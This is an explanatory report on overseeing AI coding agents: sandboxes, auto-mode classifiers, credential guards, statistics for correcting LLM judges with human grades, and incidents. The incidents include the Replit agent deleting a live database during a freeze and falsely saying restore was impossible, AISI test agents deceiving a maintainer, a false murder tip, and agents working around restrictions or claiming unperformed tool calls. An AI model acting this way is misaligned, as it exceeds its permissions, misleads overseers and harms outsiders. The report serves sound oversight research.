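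OpenAI's reviewer can look things up, and it reads the agent's visible messages and tool results, which Anthropic deliberately withholds. It could find out where the name of a job came from, but the agent's account of events could also mislead it. Withholding this material worked better in Anthropic's test, though that result may not apply to a reviewer that can check the facts.

Neither company presents its system as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues say theirs isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make harmless-looking requests or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed. Ordinary mistakes inside the sandbox can also go unreviewed. Wu, Chen and colleagues note that most of the harm in their tests wouldn't reach Codex's reviewer, because it happens inside the project folder. The user can restore any file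 version saved in the read-only history, but would still lose any work done since the last save.

Sandboxes take effort to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability the agent needs. OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox's limits when too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, for instance by letting the agent write to one more folder. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended isolated environments even with the classifier switched on. The two protections work well together because they fail in different ways. A sandbox can't detect a bad action within its limits, and a classifier can misjudge any action it reviews.

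Undo also limits damage without requiring a correct decision beforehand, but someone has to notice the damage. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested a system that showed the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and let it reverse them. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and three of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Undo did not help overall on a broader set of tasks that included leaks, because nobody can take back a password once it has left the computer.

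A system can keep the credentials for irreversible actions away from the agent. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a separate program hold the credential for an action such as merging code into a team's main version. The program acts only if it finds a recorded approval for that exact version of the code under the current policy. If the agent changes the code after a person has reviewed it, the approval no longer counts. Many current agents can use their user's credentials, so an approval prompt may be the only check before their actions reach the server.

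The design also allows rules for automatic approval, but whoever writes one must state which cases it covers, what it doesn't check and how to reverse a mistake. A record of people agreeing with the rule in the past isn't enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the record-keeping on 271,035 past decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance. They didn't run it in a live system, so they show that the scheme is feasible but not that it prevents harm.

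### What people still have to decide

An automated check needs a description of what belongs to the user's organisation. By default, auto mode treats only the current project and the servers linked to it as trusted, so someone has to list the organisation's other code repositories, storage and internal services, and say which systems hold sensitive data. Anthropic suggests writing this in ordinary language, as one would for a new engineer, and starting with the code repositories and main internal services, because they cause the most common false alarms.

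People also write the rules for what the agent may do. Claude Code distinguishes several kinds:

| Kind of rule | Effect | Can the user's consent override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission-system denial | Blocks matching commands before the classifier sees them | No |
| Hard denial | The classifier always refuses | No |
| Soft denial | The classifier refuses unless an exception applies | Yes, if the user names the exact action |
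| Exception | Lifts a soft denial for a routine action | Not needed |
| Forced checkpoint | Always asks a person, even in auto mode | The person decides each time |

A developer can add a personal exception that lifts an organisation's soft denial, so a company that wants a firm limit has to use one of the first two kinds of rule. Permission-system denials and forced checkpoints match the wording of a command, which makes them predictable, but an agent may accidentally avoid them by writing the same command differently. A limit that the user only mentions in conversation is weaker still. The classifier treats "don't push" as a prohibition, but the prohibition can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

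Claude Code can now look through the project and recent commands to draft a description of the user's trusted systems, and sometimes rules as well. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit single entries afterwards. This saves work, but the person who should be setting the limits goes back to approving a finished draft. Writing the rules from scratch isn't reliably better, since the people who did so in Yan's experiment mostly postponed the decision. It therefore makes sense for someone who knows the organisation's systems to set the rules once for everybody, with strict defaults for whatever they leave out.

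The remaining decisions depend on what the user wants in a particular case. In auto mode, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does, normally only once. Naming the action and its target like this leaves the classifier less to infer, but users often don't know in advance what the agent will propose. According to Anthropic, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them, so a user who wants the agent to ask should say so at the start.

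## How few human judgements can keep automated judges accurate?

The error rates of automated checks, such as auto mode's 17% miss rate for overeager actions, come from comparing the checks' decisions with people's. People can't grade every action, so anyone who relies on a check needs to know how many human grades are enough. The same problem arises with an automated judge, an AI model that grades another AI system's outputs or actions. For example, a company might use one to estimate how often a new version of its agent does what users asked, across 100,000 sessions that nobody has time to read.

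Even an inaccurate judge can help produce an accurate average score if people grade a small random sample of sessions and the company uses their grades to correct the judge's average. A few dozen human grades give a rough estimate and a few hundred give a fairly precise one, whether the judge grades 10,000 sessions or a million. The corrected average can help the company decide whether to release the agent, but it doesn't show which sessions the judge got wrong.

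### From bulk labelling to checking a sample

People used to grade AI answers in bulk to train and test models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, people compared pairs of answers, and developers trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. That model could grade far more answers than people could. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which relied less on human judgement. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but a model used a short list of written principles to judge which were less harmful.

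Testing changed in a similar way. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using strong language models to grade open-ended answers, because human preferences were costly to collect and simple programs couldn't score questions with no single correct answer. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now also use these grades as rewards in training and to filter training data that other models have written.

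People now write the criteria and grade a sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), for example, experts scored 15 of 54 test cases for code quality, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. The paper describes this as a weakness, because its figures for agreement with the "correct" labels mostly measure agreement with another model.

Researchers commonly collect some expert ratings, show that the LLM judge agrees with them well enough, then discard the ratings and report only the judge's scores, according to Kim (2026) in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that most evaluation systems either treat a judge's grades as the truth or rely on informal fixes such as asking the judge several times.

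### Correcting the raw score

A judge's raw score is the share of outputs it marks as correct. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) adjust this score with a 1978 formula for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity, q1, which is the share of correct outputs it marks as correct, and its specificity, q0, which is the share of incorrect outputs it marks as incorrect. If "correct" means that an action is harmless, q0 is the catch rate and 1 − q1 is the false-alarm rate.

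The judge passes most of the correct outputs and, by mistake, some of the incorrect ones. If the true accuracy is θ, then on average

raw score = q1·θ + (1 − q0)·(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (raw score + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose q1 is 0.9, q0 is 0.7, and an agent gets 400 of 1,000 tasks right. The judge passes 360 of the 400 successes and 180 of the 600 failures, so the raw score is 54%. The formula recovers the true accuracy: (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.6 = 40%.

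This judge overestimates accuracies below 75% and underestimates those above it. If an agent's true accuracy rose from 40% to 90%, its measured accuracy would rise only from 54% to 84%.

In practice nobody knows q0 and q1 exactly. Researchers estimate them from a calibration set, a small sample that both people and the judge have graded. If the judge has graded so many outputs that chance hardly affects its raw score, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

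[(1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

where m0 and m1 are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs in the calibration set. The denominator shows why weak judges cause trouble. If q0 + q1 is close to 1, the judge passes bad outputs almost as often as good ones, and the formula greatly magnifies any error in the estimates.

In one setting that Lee and colleagues examine, about 200 human-graded examples give a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That setting is unusually favourable because the raw score is 30%, which is what this judge would give an agent that never succeeded, and the interval can't extend below zero. In the 54% case, 200 randomly chosen examples give a 95% interval from about 31% to 49%.

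People could do better with the same effort by ignoring the judge. If they grade 200 random outputs and report the average, the interval runs from about 33% to 47%. Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats this method. A judge that is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect outputs must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are correct. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

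### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference gets more out of the same human grades. Instead of estimating two separate error rates, it measures the judge's average error on the calibration set and subtracts it:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs − (judge's average − human average on the calibration set)

Suppose the automated judge passes 54% of the calibration set and people pass 40% of it. The judge's pass rate is 14 points too high, so if it passes 55% of all the outputs, the corrected estimate is 41%.

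A refined version gives the judge's scores more weight the better they track human grades. If they don't track human grades at all, the weight falls to zero, leaving only the human average. With a large enough sample, this version does at least as well as human grades alone. The table applies the published formulas to the worked example, assuming 200 randomly chosen human grades and a very large number of grades from the judge.

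| Method | 95% interval when the true accuracy is 40% |
|---|---|
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 31% to 49% |
| Human grades alone | 33% to 47% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 34% to 46% |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 35% to 45% |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction by sensitivity and specificity unless the judge is perfect. The paper also compares the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with only 41 to 49 human labels for each pair of models. The sensitivity and specificity correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are nearly useless. Prediction-powered inference gave intervals of 35 to 44 points, and its weighted version gave 27 to 30. The judges were poor, with specificity and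 sensitivity (q0 + q1) adding up to as little as 1.14. The correction divides by that sum minus 1, so it divided by as little as 0.14 and multiplied errors about sevenfold.

### When the data change

The less precise correction still works if the agent's success rate changes after people have graded the calibration set. Prediction-powered inference doesn't, because the judge's average error depends on how many outputs are correct. In the table below, the calibration set comes from the original agent in the worked example, and the last two columns show each method's estimates.

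| Change since calibration | True accuracy | Raw score | Sensitivity and specificity | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 54% | 40% | 40% |
| The agent improves, and the judge's error rates stay the same | 80% | 78% | 80% | 64% |
| The judge catches only 50% of failures, down from 70% | 40% | 66% | 60% | 52% |

Both methods fail if the judge's error rates change, and in this example the sensitivity and specificity correction does worse. Lee and colleagues assume that the error rates stay the same because researchers normally use the same judge and instructions throughout. The assumption is doubtful for a new version of an agent, which may fail in less obvious ways or describe its failures more persuasively.

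*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example of a judge whose errors depend on what it is grading. A student adds style rules to a feedback tool to make its writing plainer, and a judge with a hidden bias towards long answers scores the results out of 25. The judge scores the plainer version 0.08 points lower than the original. After correction with 15 human grades for each version, the plainer version scores 1.43 points higher, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The data are simulated, but bias towards length is well documented in automated judges. Applying a single correction to both versions would not have fixed the problem, because the bias favours one of them.

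The safest policy is to have people grade a fresh random sample whenever the agent, the judge or the kind of work changes substantially. The calibration set then comes from the same data as the score it corrects, which makes prediction-powered inference a better choice than the sensitivity and specificity correction. Between samples, the company can use the sensitivity and specificity correction as a stopgap if it has reason to think that only the success rate has changed.

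### How many human grades are enough?

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition (each model, prompt or version being compared) and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. People should choose the items at random and exclude any they used to tune the judge's instructions, because those would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Thirty human grades make the statistics reasonably dependable but not precise. For an agent that succeeds half the time, 30 human grades alone leave an uncertainty of about 18 points either way. How much a judge reduces this depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its grades and people's, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). With a ρ² of 0.4 and 1,000 outputs graded by the judge, the estimate is as precise as one from about 49 human grades alone, and the uncertainty falls to about 14 points. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ²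 of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2. In the worked example, ρ² is about 0.35.

Kim provides a formula for planning the sample size. A study that would need n* human grades without a judge needs at least n*·(1 − ρ²) with one, however many outputs the judge grades. With a ρ² of 0.7, for example, 65 human grades and 2,000 judge grades are as informative as 200 human grades alone. More judge grades could reduce the 65 human grades only to 60. The table applies the formula to an agent that succeeds about half the time, the case that needs the most grades.

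| Uncertainty either way (95% interval) | No judge | ρ² = 0.2 | ρ² = 0.4 | ρ² = 0.7 | ρ² = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 77 | 58 | 29 | 10 |
| 5 points | 384 | 307 | 230 | 115 | 38 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 1,921 | 1,441 | 720 | 240 |

The sample of 10 in the top row is below Arawjo's minimum, so it is too small to rely on. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many grades. These sample sizes apply only to estimating averages, not to finding rare failures. If an agent causes serious harm in 1 session in 1,000, a random sample of 30 sessions has only a 3% chance of including a case.

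Having people grade more of the items where the judge is weak saves a little more. A judge can be reliable on some questions and poor on others. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria. In Kim's example, the judge grades 500 outputs of a kind it handles well (ρ² = 0.8) and 500 of a kind it handles badly (ρ² = 0.3). People need to grade 33 of the first and 61 of the second to match 200 human grades, which is only about seven fewer than the 101 or so needed with a uniform sample. Even in the most favourable cases Kim examined, the saving was about 13%.

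*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing, item by item, which ones a person should grade. It selects items more often when the human grade is hard to predict, then gives extra weight to grades from the kinds of item it rarely selects, so that the average isn't skewed. On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human grades to produce an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

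Both figures are much higher than the 384 human grades that would give a 95% interval of that width without an automated judge. Much of the difference arises because this method allows people to look at the results after every label and stop once the estimate is precise enough, whereas an ordinary interval is valid only if they fix the sample size in advance. For a one-off test with a fixed budget, the ordinary approach needs fewer human grades for the same precision.

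An automated judge's scores can need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems, where a sound statistical test should wrongly report a difference about 5% of the time. With pass-or-fail grades and agreement of 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, tests on a biased judge's raw scores wrongly reported a difference about 37% of the time. With ratings from 1 to 5, the risk on most measures was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge's scores have little noise to hide a small bias, so the bias looks like a real difference.

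### The halving limit

Cutting the number of human labels by 70% or 90% requires a judge that is considerably better than the model it grades. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that if the judge is no more accurate than that model, correcting the judge's grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The result covers pass-or-fail grades on a random sample and applies to every unbiased correction method, however many outputs the judge grades.

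The proof first shows that the best possible method makes each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, the same relationship as in Kim's formula. It then shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge's grades are right no more often than the model's answers, so in that case each human label is worth at most two.

Suppose an agent gets 950 of 1,000 tasks right and the judge grades 950 of them correctly, so there are 50 failures and 50 wrong grades. At best, the judge flags all 50 failures but also wrongly flags 50 successes. Half of its flags are then false, and a person has to check them to find out which. This judge reduces the number of human grades needed by 47%. If it instead misses 20 failures and wrongly flags 30 successes, the reduction is only 27%.

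Now suppose the same judge, still right 95% of the time, grades an agent that succeeds on only half of its 1,000 tasks. The agent fails 500 tasks, and the judge's 50 errors are few by comparison. If the judge marks 25 failures as successes and 25 successes as failures, it reduces the number of human grades needed by 81%. The judge is equally accurate in both cases but much more useful for the weaker agent.

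The limit matters most for the strongest models. As a model improves, its failures become rarer and harder to distinguish from the judge's mistakes. A company can use its best model to grade weaker ones, but it has no better model to grade its best. Leading models also tend to differ by only a few percentage points, so comparing them requires the most human grades. If a comparison needs 2,400 human grades without a judge, it would still need at least 1,200 with a judge no better than the models it grades.

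An uncorrected judge can rank better models lower, because it marks down their correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that on yes-or-no questions the ranking reverses completely if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some it doesn't. They also used GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on a broad multiple-choice exam, to grade a stronger model and hypothetical improved versions of it. GPT-4's labels badly distorted the ranking.

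The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. With pass-or-fail grades, the reduction in human judgements needed exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and it was often considerably smaller. Letting the judge give a confidence level instead of a simple verdict helped a little. Today's judges are much better, but so are the models they grade, and the limit depends on how the two compare.

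The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is substantially easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it could reduce the number of outputs people need to grade by a factor of up to four, instead of two. Many agent tasks are easier to check than to do. Cleaning up a team's branches might take an agent a hundred steps, but a judge can tell immediately from the server's log whether the agent deleted a branch the user wanted to keep.

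### Experts who write the tests

A company can reuse some human judgement by building it into the checks themselves. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes that experts write the tests and rules before an evaluation begins and software then applies them to every new version of an agent. The name distinguishes this role from "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

The experts describe the field the agent works in and write "traps", situations likely to make it fail, such as a customer who pushes a financial agent for unsuitable advice. The experts also define several points of view for automated judges, such as safety or privacy, and write scoring instructions. Audit rules set out what evidence must support a finding, and fallback rules cover failures of the test itself, such as an unreadable response from a judge.

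Writing all this costs more at first but less for each test. The approach breaks even after N* evaluations:

N* = cost of writing the tests / (cost of a human review − cost of an automated run − share flagged × cost of reviewing a flagged run)

Suppose the tests cost $20,000 to write, an automated run costs $10, a human review costs $200, and people still review the 10% of runs that the software flags. The approach then pays for itself after 118 runs. The formula includes only costs, so it applies only if the automated evaluation is good enough to replace the human one.

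Bousetouane, who works at ProofAgent.ai, tested the approach with the company's own software on agents for finance, medical triage and programming. The tests covered 47 combinations of agent, field and judge, with 23,500 agent turns in total. Some agents claimed to have saved or updated a record without calling the tool that does so, and others skipped required compliance checks. The agent's answer alone doesn't reveal these failures, but a program can find them by comparing the answer with the log of tool calls. Small judge models could therefore expose failures in agents built on much stronger models.

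The judges' overall ratings were less trustworthy. The smallest model gave a median score of 7.76 and the largest 6.27. The judges didn't all assess the same combinations, but Bousetouane interprets the pattern as leniency in the smaller models. The study didn't calibrate these ratings against human experts, so they still need the kind of correction described above. Audit rules work better for facts that appear in the log, while a human-graded sample works better for questions of quality or consent. A random sample can also reveal failures that the experts didn't anticipate when they wrote the traps.

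### What a human sample can't fix

All of these corrections treat the human grade as the truth, but people disagree, sometimes for good reasons. In Yan's experiment, 12% of participants refused to let the assistant call the airport. A calibration set that records only the majority view would count the call as acceptable, and the corrected score would hide the minority's objections. When people disagree consistently, reporting how they split is more informative than forcing a single answer. If they disagree because the criteria are vague, the criteria need to be clarified first. Arawjo advises against using an automated judge at all unless human graders can reach substantial agreement.

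Graders can also change their criteria as they see more outputs. Someone might start by failing every session in which the agent touched an extra file, then decide after 50 sessions that temporary files don't matter. The early and late grades then measure different things, and the correction averages over both. Graders can reduce this problem by settling the criteria on a separate practice set first. They can also regrade some early sessions at the end, without seeing their original grades, to check whether their standards have changed.

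Adding more automated judges doesn't replace the human sample, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 models answered questions about how sentences relate to each other, such as whether one contradicts another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. So if 30 of 32 judges approve an agent's work, that is much weaker evidence than it appears.

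Li, Yu and Li also looked for better panels of five or seven judges. Replacing at most two of the most accurate judges with models that ranked lower individually made the panels' errors more varied, but raised their accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference works the same way with a panel as with one judge, because it doesn't assume that the judges' errors are independent.

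The hardest cases are those where people can't tell whether the work is right, as often happened with the hidden defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, and graders pass all of its correct work and half of its faulty work. They will report an accuracy of 80%, and prediction-powered inference will move any judge's score towards 80%, even if the judge's original score was closer to the true 60%. More grades from the same people will make the estimate look more certain but won't correct it.

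Researchers can apply the sensitivity and specificity formula to the human graders by planting known faults and recording how many the graders catch. If the graders catch half of them and never reject good work, the formula corrects a measured accuracy of 80% to (0.8 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1 − 1) = 60%. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to establish when the graders can't spot the real ones.

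## Does less supervision of agents lead to more harm?

How much harm results from removing human reviewers, who already miss many dangerous actions, depends on what replaces them. A company can stop asking people for approval and add nothing, or it can add another safeguard, such as an automated check, a sandbox or a credential that cannot delete anything. People who argue about agents' autonomy often cite evidence about one of these changes as if it applied to the other.

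If agents attempt 1,000 dangerous commands and reviewers stop 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, 864 go through. Removing the reviewers lets all 1,000 through, an increase of 16%, while replacing them with a check that stops 89% lets only 110 through. But if the reviewers are careful and stop 95%, only 50 go through. Removing these reviewers multiplies the harm by 20, and even replacing them with the 89% check more than doubles it.

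This arithmetic holds the amount of work fixed, but agents probably attempt more work when they are supervised less, because people who answer fewer prompts can start more jobs. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. If each job became 10% less likely to do harm but people started 25% more jobs, total harm would still rise by 12.5%.

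Some agents already seem to run without human approval or any other safeguard. In the API sample from February, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a person who approves actions. Claude saw none for the other 20%, though some may have had safeguards outside the transcript. Anthropic scored how risky the calls looked and did not measure the harm they did.

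### Flagged sessions under manual approval and auto mode

The best usage data on replacing manual approval come from May and June 2026. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that allow it to use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe it was. On the ten-point severity scale, deleting rows from a live database scores 7. Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

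Anthropic cites this gap as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it.

Users chose their own mode, since auto mode did not become the default until August. Someone about to change a live database has a good reason to keep approvals on, and Anthropic advises people to review such changes. If manual sessions contain more work on live systems, they will also contain more damage to live systems, even if the approvals prevent some of it. Anthropic's API data include examples of riskier tasks getting less autonomy. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 out of 10 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. The developer survey by Wu and colleagues found much less matching of supervision to the task, and large differences between people. That weakens this explanation but makes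 it more likely that the two modes attract different users.

Looking only at flagged sessions could by itself create a gap in harm rates between the two modes. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious unintended harm. The safety systems flag all the harmful sessions, plus enough harmless ones to bring the total to 1,000 under manual approval and 2,625 under auto mode. The harm rates among flagged sessions are then 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. Auto mode sessions might well attract more flags, because they can run longer and contain more actions that look suspicious. But some of those flags may mark actions that auto mode blocked, in which case the lower rate would reflect real protection.

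Anthropic did not publish how many sessions there were in each mode or how many it flagged. The gap could quite plausibly be due to chance if it flagged 100 sessions per mode, but that would be unlikely if it flagged 1,000.

The grading could also favour auto mode. To decide whether harm was unintended, the grading model had to judge what the user had authorised, which is what auto mode's classifier most often gets wrong. If the grader makes the same mistakes, it will miss some of the harmful actions that the classifier let through. Having people grade a sample from each mode, as described in the previous section, would show how large this problem is.

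Some actions in the manual approval sessions also ran without a person seeing them, because many users had allow-rules. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore come from commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison includes people's real habits, so it is useful for choosing a default setting, but it is less useful for judging what a careful reviewer adds. Anthropic gave no matching figure for sessions that bypass permission checks altogether, so the effect of removing approval without replacing it can't be judged from these data.

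In the tester experiment, the people and the check judged the same commands, which avoids the problems of self-selection and flagging. Its result was in the same direction. Together, the two results make it fairly likely that replacing routine approvals with auto mode doesn't raise harm for typical users, but they don't support that conclusion for someone who reads every command.

For some users, auto mode adds supervision. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted it because repeated prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks completely. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included at least one refusal by the classifier, though a refusal may be a false alarm. Anthropic also describes three cases among its own staff in which auto mode stopped Claude. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand machine-like units in a shared cluster and had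 queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Both actions were worth stopping, but Anthropic chose these examples itself, and nobody knows whether a person would have approved the actions.

### Fewer interventions and more success

Anthropic's staff also came to intervene less often in their Claude Code sessions. The average fell from 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this as part of a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

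Claude Code improved over those months, which could easily explain both changes, because a better agent succeeds more often and needs less correction. If staff had still intervened 5.4 times per session in December, the success rate might have doubled anyway, or more than doubled. The two figures also appear to cover different work, because the interventions are averaged per session and the success rate is for only the hardest of four task categories. Claude itself sorted the tasks by difficulty and judged whether they had succeeded.

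Success is also a poor measure of harm. If an agent deletes every old branch, including one that a colleague still needs, Claude might grade the task as a success. The figures are good evidence that people could step in less without losing productivity, over a period when the tools were improving, but they contain almost no information about damage.

Comparing users at a single point in time would mix the effect of supervision with the effect of expertise. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that experts got more work from each instruction and succeeded more often. Sessions with fewer instructions per unit of work would therefore tend to succeed more often, even if the amount of supervision made no difference.

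Anthropic's other argument for an overhang compares the length of turns in Claude Code with an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Almost no turns in Claude Code last close to that long. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly, because METR's tests had no real-world consequences and the five hours are a person's working time, not the agent's. A 50% success rate is also a reason to check an agent's work, at least where failures do damage.

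### The Replit deletion

Incidents better show what can go wrong when nothing effective replaces approval. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, deleted a live database during a 12-day experiment by the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The project was under a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reported that the agent also had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

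The agent was supposed to get Lemkin's approval for changes, but this requirement existed only as text in its instructions, and an agent meant for development work could reach live data. It made the deletion without asking. If it had asked, Lemkin could very probably have stopped it, because any request to change the database during a freeze is suspicious. Lemkin wouldn't have had to pick one bad request out of fifty harmless ones.

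The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work, and Fortune (2025) also reported that Lemkin had recovered the data. The loss could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent, so Lemkin's most useful contribution was checking the agent's claim after the damage.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes, most of which don't depend on anyone's attention. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which would have prevented this deletion whether or not the agent followed its instructions. It also began to improve its restore function. According to NDTV, it was also developing a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking changes to their code.

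### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

The most serious of these cases happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that figure. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

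AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to find out what the models could do. The agents ran on machines isolated from AISI's other systems and did not reach those systems. But no person or program was monitoring the runs for actions outside the test. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI concludes that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

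A project maintainer who had no part in the test caught the worst attempt in time. Maintainers know their own code and routinely turn proposals down, advantages that someone answering approval prompts usually lacks. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, people approved about a third of the changes agents proposed, compared with 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Even so, AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

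The agent's reasoning might have misled someone at AISI who followed the runs live. In simulated versions of the test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A supervisor would have done better to look at the agent's actions, such as a message to a stranger's account, than at its reasons for them. The finding also suggests that developers could try a check that takes little effort, asking a separate copy of the model whether an action would harm real people before it reaches anyone outside.

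The test conditions were unusual. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge seem unsolvable to the agent within the intended scope, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. The case shows that capable agents can go beyond the intended scope when the usual controls are off, but not how often they would do so at an ordinary company.

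### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

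The best-known case involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent example tasks on random webpages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a site that collects information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and submitted a form indicating that it might know something about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who first heard of it from Anthropic on 7 October.

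Anyone who saw the false murder tip before the agent submitted it would probably have stopped it, because a tip is much easier to understand than a shell command and no reasonable test requires a false one. But the agent chose its own tasks on random sites, and apparently nobody had to approve what it sent. A rule against submitting forms to live websites would have worked as well as a reviewer, without requiring anyone to stay alert.

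Later review failed too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. They learned of it 81 days after it was submitted. A small random audit would probably have missed the tip, but searching the logs for forms sent to outside websites would have been far more likely to find it. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on it before Anthropic noticed.

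Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A replacement for human approval has to account for this. Auto mode tells a blocked agent to look for a safer route, which suits an agent that has misjudged one command but gives a persistent agent another chance to get around the restriction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter system that the company now uses in its own test environments. A classifier detects when a model aggressively tries to probe or escape the environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is more disruptive when the alarm is false, but it prevents the agent from trying another route.

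### Incidents without a denominator

These cases don't show that agents do more harm without human approval, because harm with approval attracts less attention. If an agent deletes a database after its user clicks "yes", the deletion looks like human error and may never reach the news. Also, no one counts the unsupervised sessions in which nothing went wrong.

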